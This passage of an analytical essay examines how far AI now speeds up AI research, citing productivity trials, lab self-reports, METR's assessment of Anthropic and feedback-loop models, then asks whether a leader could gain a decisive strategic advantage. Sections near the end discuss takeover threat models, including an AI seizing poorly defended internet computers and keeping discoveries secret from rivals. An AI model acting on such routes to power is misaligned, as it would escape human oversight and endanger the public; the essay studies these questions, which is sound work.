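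The stock of chips also grows, by about 3.3-fold a year according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and a firm with better AI can earn more money and buy a larger share. So a shortage of computing power could slow AI research to the rate at which the chip supply grows, which is still very fast by the standards of most industries. A small group trying to get ahead in secret would find the shortage harder to avoid. It would have to buy or rent chips in the same market as everyone else, and a sudden order for a large part of the world's supply would attract attention.

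### Writing software and reviewing it

Software development gives more direct evidence of what happens when one stage speeds up and the others don't. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports such a bottleneck at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before the company accepts them. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

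The company reached its target after ten months. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, although the researchers' main estimate of the gain from AI itself is about 1.5 times. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

Machines did most of the extra checking. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also became less thorough. Only 21 per cent of pull requests received a written comment from a person, down from 39 per cent, and reviewers approved many others without comment. Because total volume rose, the number of pull requests with a written human comment still grew, but only by a factor of about 1.7, not much more than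 the number of reviewers. Careful human review therefore remained a bottleneck, which the company avoided by skipping it for most of the new code.

This supports the reply that people can reorganise work to need less of a scarce input, but the reply is hard to assess because the drawbacks may take years to appear. He and his colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, but they had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain. They consider the company an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. In its older code, the estimated gain from adopting AI was smaller, at 12 per cent, and could have been due to chance.

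Unlike the inventor, the company could also risk letting some mistakes through, because programmers can usually reverse a bad change to software within minutes. If the inventor skipped the checks on a brain implant, she might need another operation to correct her mistake, and she would have to plan it with the brain that the faulty device had affected.

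## How far AI systems now speed up AI research

AI companies use AI tools to write software, including some of the software that trains the next generation of those tools. Engineers at Anthropic, for example, now use Claude, the company's family of AI models, to write most of the code that goes into building its successors. This practice is the closest existing case to the inventor's loop, in which she would use each device to design the next one.

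The inventor owns the only device, whereas thousands of researchers at several competing companies use AI systems, and anyone can buy a version of them. She also remains in charge of every redesign, so her own limits still constrain the process, while an AI system might eventually do the whole job without a human. Yudkowsky's objection to Engelbart's tools, that they never improved the brain that used them, would not apply to a program that did the thinking itself.

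### Work done, tasks completed and progress made

People who claim that AI speeds up AI research may mean the share of the work that AI does, its speed at one task, or how fast the whole field advances. The inventor needs the whole field to speed up, which is by far the hardest of the three to measure.

If researchers spend a fifth of their time writing code, and an AI system takes over all the coding at 50 times their speed, then by Amdahl's law research as a whole becomes only about 1.24 times as fast, because the other four-fifths of the work still takes as long as before.

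AI can write a high share of a team's code without taking over any of the team's work. If a team keeps writing 1,000 lines of code a week and its AI system adds another 4,000, AI's share is 80 per cent. The extra code may be very useful, or it may be code that nobody had thought worth writing.

Even when researchers do become much more productive, the gain shrinks on its way to better AI models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

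software progress ∝ (research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research computing power)<sup>0.45</sup>

If AI makes researchers four times as productive but they have no more computing power, software improves 4<sup>0.55</sup> (about 2.1) times as fast. If large experiments set a hard limit, the gain will be smaller.

Models also improve because companies train them with more chips, and cleverer researchers don't directly speed that up. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of both trends. In one, algorithms improve enough each year for developers to reach the same result with a third of the computing power they needed the year before. The computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold a year. On these figures, algorithms account for about 42 per cent of progress, so if they improved 2.1 times as fast, overall progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast. If algorithms improve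 tenfold a year, as another estimate suggests, overall progress would be about 1.7 times as fast. A researcher could therefore accurately report a fourfold gain at a company whose models were improving only 1.5 times as fast.

### Trials with software developers

The best-known controlled trial comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools on each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they thought it had saved them 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

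This is strong evidence that people can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. It is much weaker evidence about current tools, because the models dated from early 2025 and the developers knew their projects so well that a tool could add little.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported the results the following February. Developers from the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, though both margins of error included a slowdown. The results were also less reliable because some developers refused to join a study that would make them do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who joined, between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the true gain was probably larger.

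The remaining evidence comes from surveys. In an early 2026 METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The developers in the first trial had overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents did the same, the true range would run from slightly slower to about a third faster. There is no particular reason to expect the same error in both groups, but the possibility of an error that large makes the survey weak evidence of how much AI speeds up work.

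### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

AI companies have much better data on AI research than anyone else, but they also have an interest in how it looks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their value.

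One of Anthropic's examples shows how hard it is to value the extra work. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic had long put it off and would hardly have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the fixes made its system more reliable but did not save four years of research.

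Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March. The median respondent thought that Claude Mythos Preview, then its best model, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's findings on how developers overestimate their gains from AI. METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in a risk report, provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it.

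In one test, Anthropic gives every new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

How much faster a model can make the code depends on how wasteful the original is, and Anthropic warns against treating the result as a real training speed-up. METR ran a similar test on code with much less waste left to remove. Enthusiasts compete to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took people about 16 hours of work, much of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models the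 optimised code and up to $10,000 each in computing power. According to The Decoder, AI agents had made only small contributions so far.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent in this position to an apple-picking robot. It quickly strips the lower branches, but this early progress doesn't show that it can reach the top of the tree. A better robot can reach higher. Whether AI research takes off depends partly on whether each new model brings further improvements within reach faster than the easy ones run out, which Hanson and Yudkowsky have long disagreed about.

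Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 per cent of the time. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51 per cent.

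But Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher went wrong. In 127 other cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If researchers went wrong in one decision out of ten, Mythos Preview would have the better idea about a quarter of the time. This could still help a researcher a great deal if she could tell when the model's idea was better than her own.

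In another experiment, Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do, after about a week of work. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Agents should do best on problems that come with a reliable score. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

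### An index of automated research

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as a way for outsiders to see how much of AI development is done by AI. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal July records and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far they had automated it.

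The ratings run from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI does the work with no human in the loop). At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26 per cent of the work had reached this level by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large portions of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

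The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, a remarkable change even though Claude itself did the rating. But the index measures how much work AI does, and the same figures could fit many different speed-ups. Suppose the percentages were shares of researchers' time, and the work that Claude leads took them no time. If the 64 per cent on which it only collaborates took half as long, research would go 2.4 times as fast. If collaboration saved only a tenth of the time, research would go about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators check these measures.

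OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, describes a similar situation. The company says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day its research staff worked. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's total working time.

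An agent's day of work isn't worth a person's, though, and OpenAI gives several reasons for caution. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Each researcher was running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but researchers also had far more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' effort.

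### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out from public data whether the loop can drive itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI capabilities would keep growing faster and faster even with no further growth in staff or computing power. In their main model, research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

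- the returns to research effort, *r*
- the proportional rise in research effort for each extra unit of AI capability
- the rise in capability that comes from better algorithms

If the product is above 1, the loop sustains itself.

They take *r* to be 1, because algorithms had been getting about three times as efficient each year while the resources for research also roughly tripled. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a tripling of algorithmic efficiency is worth about seven points (6.5 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 3). The condition then becomes

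1 × *e* × 6.5 > 1

where *e* is the extra research effort per point. It has to be above 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would need to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has measured *e* directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate by comparing two dates. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. By the time of Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher, Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that figure, but even if it is right, it implies a gain of only 9 per cent a point, because 1.09<sup>16</sup> is about 4. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

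On these figures the strength of the loop is about 0.56, which is too weak for a runaway. If a company permanently increases its research effort by 1 per cent, its algorithms in the model eventually improve by 1 per cent directly, by another 0.56 per cent because the improved AI helps with research, by 0.32 per cent on the next round, and so on. The total approaches 2.3 per cent. A loop of this strength would therefore more than double the long-run rate at which algorithms improve, but the rate would then stop rising.

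The estimate is also an average over a period when the tools changed enormously, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points, it would average 19 per cent a point over those 8, which is above the threshold. But if the true gain was only twofold, the average over all 16 points falls to about 4 per cent. The estimate should also be lower because the survey asked about people's output, and people are only one of the inputs to research.

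The value of *r* is just as uncertain, because it rests on a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If they improve tenfold a year, as another estimate suggests, and research resources still only triple, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to roughly 7 per cent, so the existing 9 per cent would be enough. But research resources may be growing faster too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, and counting that would push *r* back down.

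In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They listed many reasons an acceleration could fade, such as shortages of data or computing power, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate on narrow tasks that a computer can check, such as making a training program more efficient, than on everything that matters to the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the skills that improve AI. The inventor of an intelligence amplifier could similarly become extraordinarily good at refining it without getting much better at anything else. Her amplifier designs would then improve at a runaway pace, but that wouldn't give her control of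 the stock exchange by the end of the trading day.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct attempt to measure overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and other internal data, and let it interview researchers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the difference.

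This was more than some informed people had expected. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year. In September, Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more in the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the rate of progress hasn't changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. That is much harder to argue when the unreleased models are included.

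Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. He summarized METR as finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

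While METR was still working, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that he also wanted government regulation. His call is some evidence of an acceleration, because he can see the redacted figures and is asking to slow down his own product. But he could reasonably want a slowdown even at the old pace if he thought safety research was already behind.

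Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws the stronger conclusion that Anthropic has already met its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. In the filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The threshold requires capabilities to advance twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be automated research rather than more computing power or other resources. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

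Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. By his account, METR attributes 80 per cent of it to AI, but when AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong reason to buy them more computing power. He calculates that counting this extra computing power brings AI's share below 50 per cent.

In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both research labour and research computing power doubles software progress, and labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain. If computing power instead grows to 2.5 times its original level, labour has to increase by only two-thirds to double progress, and its share of the gain falls to about 40 per cent. With no extra computing power, labour would have to grow to 3.5 times its original level.

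How much of the speedup came from AI and how much from extra chips matters a great deal for a lone inventor, because her device makes her more productive but doesn't come with a data centre. It may not matter to a company that bought the chips because of AI. Anthropic could afford to give its researchers more chips as they got faster, while Clemmensen's graduate student would have had only the campus network until he took over other networks.

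Even a twofold acceleration that came entirely from AI wouldn't show that the process was running away. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The growth equation shows where such a date can come from. The growth rate doubles halfway to a blow-up, so if that took a year, there is one more year to go. The same calculation for the whole of METR's range gives very different dates:

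| Pace of progress after one year of acceleration | Further time to blow-up |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times the old rate | 3.3 years |
| 2 times | 1 year |
| 3 times | 6 months |

But a loop with a strength of 0.56 could also double the pace of algorithmic progress and then level off at about 2.3 times the rate without the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a "reproduction number" for AI progress, like an epidemic's. Improvements compound from one development cycle to the next only if this number is above 1. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be very rapid while it is still below 1.

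One year of faster progress fits both possibilities. A second year of measurements should help distinguish them, because the pace would rise much further under the first and hardly at all under the second. Outsiders could be sure of the reason only if Anthropic and its competitors kept their growth in computing power steady in the meantime, or at least disclosed it.

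## Whether the inventor could keep the lead

Even if the loop's gains compound with each cycle, the inventor may not pull far ahead of everyone else. If her ideas spread quickly enough, the whole world would speed up together. She would become rich and famous, but others could still catch up. In 1998, Vinge ranked an outcome of this kind as the most likely.

In a message included by Finney and colleagues, Hal Finney imagined an outcome in between. New ideas might leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, causing a "social shear" in which some people push ahead while others hang back. Hanson replied that economic growth had long worked this way, because there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice.

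### Sandberg's growth of differences

In his 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, Sandberg asked whether technology builds on itself faster than knowledge of it spreads. If it does, differences between people will grow, perhaps until one small group dominates everyone else. He was responding to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who argued in *Imagined Worlds* (1997) that technology widens inequality. In Dyson's account, educated people get the well-paid jobs and buy the computers, and their children grow up with advantages that become practically hereditary.

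Sandberg doubted much of this but accepted the core idea that when only a few people own a useful technology, they are more likely to get the next one early. Whether their advantage lasts depends on how soon everyone else catches up. In the 1980s Swedes called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" because hardly anyone but the rich had one, but by 1998 a sizeable part of the population did. By the same reasoning, he thought genetic enhancement would create an upper class only if it spread much more slowly than generations turn over.

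Sandberg had tried to put the question into equations that February, in a message to the Extropians list. Sandberg pictured himself with a good intelligence amplifier, which earns him enough to buy or develop a better one. His neighbour has weaker amplification and also improves, but falls further and further behind. For *N* parties, he wrote:

d*Y*<sub>n</sub>/d*t* = *k* *Y*<sub>n</sub> + *l* (Σ*Y*<sub>i</sub> − *N* *m* *Y*<sub>n</sub>)

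*Y*<sub>n</sub> is the level of party *n*, *k* is the growth rate each party would have alone, *l* is the rate at which knowledge spreads, and *m* is the cost of sharing it. Subtracting one party's equation from another's removes the shared total and leaves a gap that grows at the rate *k* − *lmN*. If sharing is cheap, the gap grows almost as fast as it would if nobody shared anything. Sandberg concluded that helping others won't close the gap unless the leader also slows down. (He also wrote that gaps stay constant when sharing is free, but in his own equation they then grow at the full rate *k*.)

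He is right about the absolute gap, but the ratio between two parties is usually a better measure of a lead. As long as *l* is above zero, the total of all the levels grows faster than the gap, by *lN*. The gap shrinks as a fraction of the total, so the ratio between any two parties tends to 1.

Suppose the inventor starts out twice as capable as her only rival. Working alone, each would double in capability every year. Suppose also that sharing takes no resources and that *l* is 0.1 per year.

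| | Inventor | Rival | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After 5 years | 146 | 114 | 32 | 1.28 |
| After 10 years | 11,862 | 10,838 | 1,024 | 1.09 |

The gap has grown a thousandfold, yet the rival is now about five weeks behind instead of more than eight months.

The equation gives everyone the same *k*, though, which doesn't fit the neighbour with the weaker amplifier. If the inventor's own growth rate stays above her rival's, the ratio settles at a value *R* given by

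*k*<sub>1</sub> − *k*<sub>2</sub> = *l* (*R* − 1/*R*)

With *l* still at 0.1, an advantage of 0.1 a year leaves her permanently 1.6 times ahead, and an advantage of 0.5 leaves her 5.2 times ahead. But *How far can AI jump* argues that one party is extremely unlikely to grow slightly faster than everyone else for a long time by chance. It would need an important innovation that nobody else had anything close to, and diffusion makes that hard to sustain.

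Hanson replied the next day, applauding the attempt but urging Sandberg to start from the models economists already used, "rather than just making up functional forms". In one such model, from 1966, Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps assumed that a follower closes a fixed fraction of its gap with the leading technology each year. The gap, as a proportion of the follower's level, then settles at the leader's growth rate divided by the catch-up rate. If the follower closes a tenth of the gap each year and the leader grows by 2 per cent, the leader ends up 20 per cent ahead. If the leader grows by 100 per cent, it ends up at 11 times the follower's level. Copying that works well in an ordinary economy could therefore be far too slow in a takeoff.

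Knowing how something works may not be enough to copy it, either. Damien Sullivan pointed out in the September 1998 discussion that Western companies made products that people elsewhere understood but could not produce, because they lacked reliable contracts and mass literacy. Sandberg wrote in October 2000 that others would stay behind because of their values or passivity, even if nothing stopped them from joining. He thought redistributing money would not fix this, because they lacked ambition.

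### When growth accelerates

The ratio behaves very differently if growth accelerates. Take the simple equation

d*x*/d*t* = *c* *x*<sup>2</sup>

in which doubling a party's ability also doubles its growth rate. This leads to a finite-time blow-up. Until that date, 1/*x* falls at the same steady speed for everyone, so the difference between the rival's 1/*x* and the leader's never changes.

Suppose the leader starts at 1 and the rival at 0.9, they share nothing, and the leader would reach infinity after 18 months.

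| Leader's level | Months since the start | Rival's level | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 17.8 | 8.3 | 12.1 |

The rival follows the same path two months later. The delay stays constant, but the leader improves more than tenfold in the last two months before the blow-up.

A small early lead can therefore become a large one without a big jump or a lasting difference in talent. *How far can AI jump* leaves out this possibility, even though a lead of 10 per cent can easily arise by chance.

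The result depends heavily on how sharply growth accelerates. In the growth equation used for self-improving loops, *x*<sup>2</sup> corresponds to a difference of 1 between λ and β. Chan and colleagues' averages for AI software put this difference at 0.39. At that value, the rival is at 56 when the leader reaches 100, a ratio of only 1.8.

Diffusion can also hold the leader back. If both parties receive the same flow of shared knowledge, as in Sandberg's equation, and sharing takes no resources, the ratio of ability between two closely matched parties shrinks while their own growth rate is below 2*l* and widens once it is above. When *l* is 0.1 a year, the ratio starts to widen once each party alone would double its ability in less than about three and a half years. If knowledge spreads ten times as fast, the threshold is a doubling time of about four months. At that faster rate, the rival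 in the 18-month example would gain on the leader until both had roughly tripled their ability, and then fall behind.

This treats the speed of diffusion as fixed, which may be wrong. Sandberg expected amplifiers to increase growth greatly, but thought they could also greatly increase diffusion. A slightly worse device would make a rival much better at working out how the leader's device works. He also wrote in his February message that if technology eventually reaches a ceiling, the differences will shrink again as everyone else reaches it. The inventor would then have a limited time to use her lead.

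### The 2008 debate on local and global takeoff

Hanson thought history showed that first movers gain less and less. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a blog post of June 2008, he counted four occasions when growth had switched to a much faster pace: the arrival of animal brains, of humans, of farming and of industry. He thought the next change might bring a doubling time of between a week and a month. Early adopters had benefited each time, but by less with each transition, and he suggested three reasons:

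- Fewer generations now pass during each doubling of the economy, so a first mover's descendants have less time to crowd out everyone else's.
- People have become better at sharing information. A species with a useful mutation can't teach it to competitors and spreads by replacing them, whereas a farmer can learn from his neighbour.
- Economies have become more dependent on each other. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much compared with the rest of Western Europe, though Western Europe gained a lot compared with other regions.

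Hanson expected only moderate inequality from the next transition, and nothing like an AI in a basement taking over the world.

Four cases aren't many, and Hanson's first reason could end up supporting the opposite conclusion. If a program can copy itself in minutes and the economy doubles in a month, thousands of generations could pass in each doubling. Hanson acknowledged that this reason was sensitive to generation times, and he relied more on the other two. One reader objected that farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret, while a company can keep an AI program's code on its own server.

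Britain tried to keep its methods secret by banning skilled artisans from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting textile machinery. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, left anyway in 1789 and had copies of the spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Richard Arkwright had patented the original in 1769, so secrecy and distance had preserved Britain's lead for about two decades. A lead that long hardly matters in an economy growing by 1 or 2 per cent a year, but it would be enormous in a takeoff.

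The subject came up again in Hanson and Yudkowsky's longer debate that November, in which Hanson discussed UberTool. Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best of several competing firms will outdo the others. He said the gap is wider if past success helps a firm win again and if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It is narrower if firms need inputs from one another, share standards, or leak information. He attributed the smaller gap in farming and industry mainly to information leaking more easily.

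Yudkowsky agreed with the factors but thought Hanson should have called the post "Local vs. Global Takeoff". He added several factors of his own, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and Hanson's factor of cumulative advantage explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and did not see why AI systems should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

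Yudkowsky also pointed out that several people can use the same good design, but an AI that seized the internet's poorly defended computers could keep other AIs off them. Clemmensen's student might have done the same.

The two also disagreed about whether insights would spread from one AI to another. Yudkowsky expected early AI systems to differ so much in design that one could hardly use what another had learned. He thought that if a system found a better way to organise its own thinking, other systems wouldn't benefit. Hanson expected developers to settle on common standards, as they have with most technologies, partly because systems that could share knowledge would do better than those that couldn't.

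So far the industry has developed more as Hanson expected. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and almost every leading language model since has used some version of it. OpenAI adopted it for its first GPT model the next year. Its eight inventors all later left Google, most of them to start or join other companies. Google was not the first company to build a hugely successful chatbot with the transformer.

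But people made that discovery and published it. Companies have since become much more secretive, and OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or design. If a system redesigned itself in private, fewer people would also understand the changes and be able to take them to a competitor. The lone inventor is safer still, because she has no employees who could leave with her methods. She would still have to hide her results, because a rival who knows that something is possible can search for it with much more confidence.

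### Bostrom on when a lead becomes decisive

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its owner dominate the world completely. Whether the front-runner gets one depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts compared with how far behind the next project is.

Past technological races give some idea of how long rivals take to catch up. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the United States. The United States launched its first satellite about four months after Sputnik. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, even with a four-month lead the first project finishes before the second starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

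Bostrom gives the example of a takeoff that lasts a year, in which one project starts six months before its nearest rival. The leader can get far ahead even though the two overlap for half a year. Suppose a system takes nine months to reach the point at which it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader then finishes three months before its rival gets to the fast part. Bostrom compared them to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap in metres widens once the first one reaches the top and speeds down the other side. In the accelerating equation, too, a constant gap in time becomes a growing gap in ability.

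A very large technological lead may still not give anyone control. Sandberg made this point about nuclear weapons. The United States had a monopoly for four years and did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. In his view, a technology lets its owner dominate only if the owner:

- has a technology that nobody can counter by other means, including simple ones such as hiding
- is far enough ahead to stop anyone else from developing something similar
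- can detect such attempts
- is willing to use the technology even if desperate groups might retaliate irrationally

An inventor who is ten times better than anyone else at designing brain interfaces meets none of these conditions automatically.

Sandberg also argued that if abilities form a continuous range, the leader always has competitors not far below and many more people below them, who could unite against anyone who looked threatening. The danger is a jump prepared in secret, which could make the leader dominant before anyone reacted. He therefore thought nearly everyone would benefit if the leading parties demanded openness from one another.

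His equation even gives the leader a reason to cooperate. With two parties, exchange benefits the leader as long as the rival's level is more than 2*m* − 1 times her own. If *m* is 0.6, she gains from exchange until she is five times ahead, and if *m* is below 0.5, she always gains. However, the equation covers only her growth rate. An inventor who cared about power over others might accept slower growth to preserve secrecy.

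### How long AI developers stay ahead

AI companies provide the best current evidence about how long leads last in a fast-moving technology. In the second half of 2024, a new model took the record on Epoch AI's index about every three months. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led for longer. No other company had a clearly better model until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus almost a year later.

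Reasoning models are a better test of diffusion because they introduced a method that sped up the whole field. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users, which made it harder to copy. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on many mathematics and programming tests, and published both the model and the method. OpenAI's true head start was longer than that, because it had worked on the method privately before September.

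Anyone can download and run an open model such as R1. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The lag in actual usefulness is probably longer, because developers trying to catch up have good reason to concentrate on the skills that popular tests measure. Downloading a model also doesn't provide the chips needed to run thousands of copies, or the staff who know how to improve it.

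All these dates are for public releases. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. A company that uses a model to speed up its own research before selling it benefits while competitors can neither test the model nor train their own systems on its answers. At Epoch's recent rate of 14 points a year, holding a model back for six months hides about seven points of progress. If the company's internal progress is twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the figure is 14 points, which is more than any new model has added to Epoch's record. But if every leading company holds its models back equally long, the lag between them stays the same, and only the public is misled about their progress.

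Three months is therefore a reasonable figure for a typical lead, though a secretive company could have a much longer one. In the accelerating equation, if a leader has a time lead *L* and would reach infinity after a time *T*, the ratio between her ability and her rival's when she reaches *X* times her starting level is

ratio = (1 + *X*<sup>*a*</sup> *L*/*T*)<sup>1/*a*</sup>

where *a* is λ − β. The next table applies this to a three-month lead, with no diffusion, at the moment when the leader is 100 times as able as she was at the start.

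| Time from the leader's start to blow-up | Ratio if *a* = 0.39 | Ratio if *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Rival has not started | Rival has not started |
| 1 year | 11 | 26 |
| 5 years | 2.0 | 6 |
| 20 years | 1.2 | 2.3 |

A three-month lead is overwhelming if the takeoff lasts weeks. If the takeoff lasts years, the same lead is an advantage that many companies already have over their competitors, and it would shrink as the technology spread.

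The one-year case is the hardest to judge, because it depends on how well the rivals can combine their work. Suppose 50 groups each trail the leader by three months. If their research adds up, together they do two to five times as much as she does. If progress depends on the single best mind, as Clemmensen believed, the 50 groups together achieve little more than one could alone, and she is 11 to 26 times ahead of them.

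A lone inventor might have a much longer lead than an AI company if nobody else was working on her idea. But a brain implant takes much longer to redesign than software. If each redesign takes her two years and doubles her ability, she will have completed two by the time a rival spends four years copying the first device. She would then be four times as able as the rival, which would help her greatly in business but still leave her poorly placed to take over the world.
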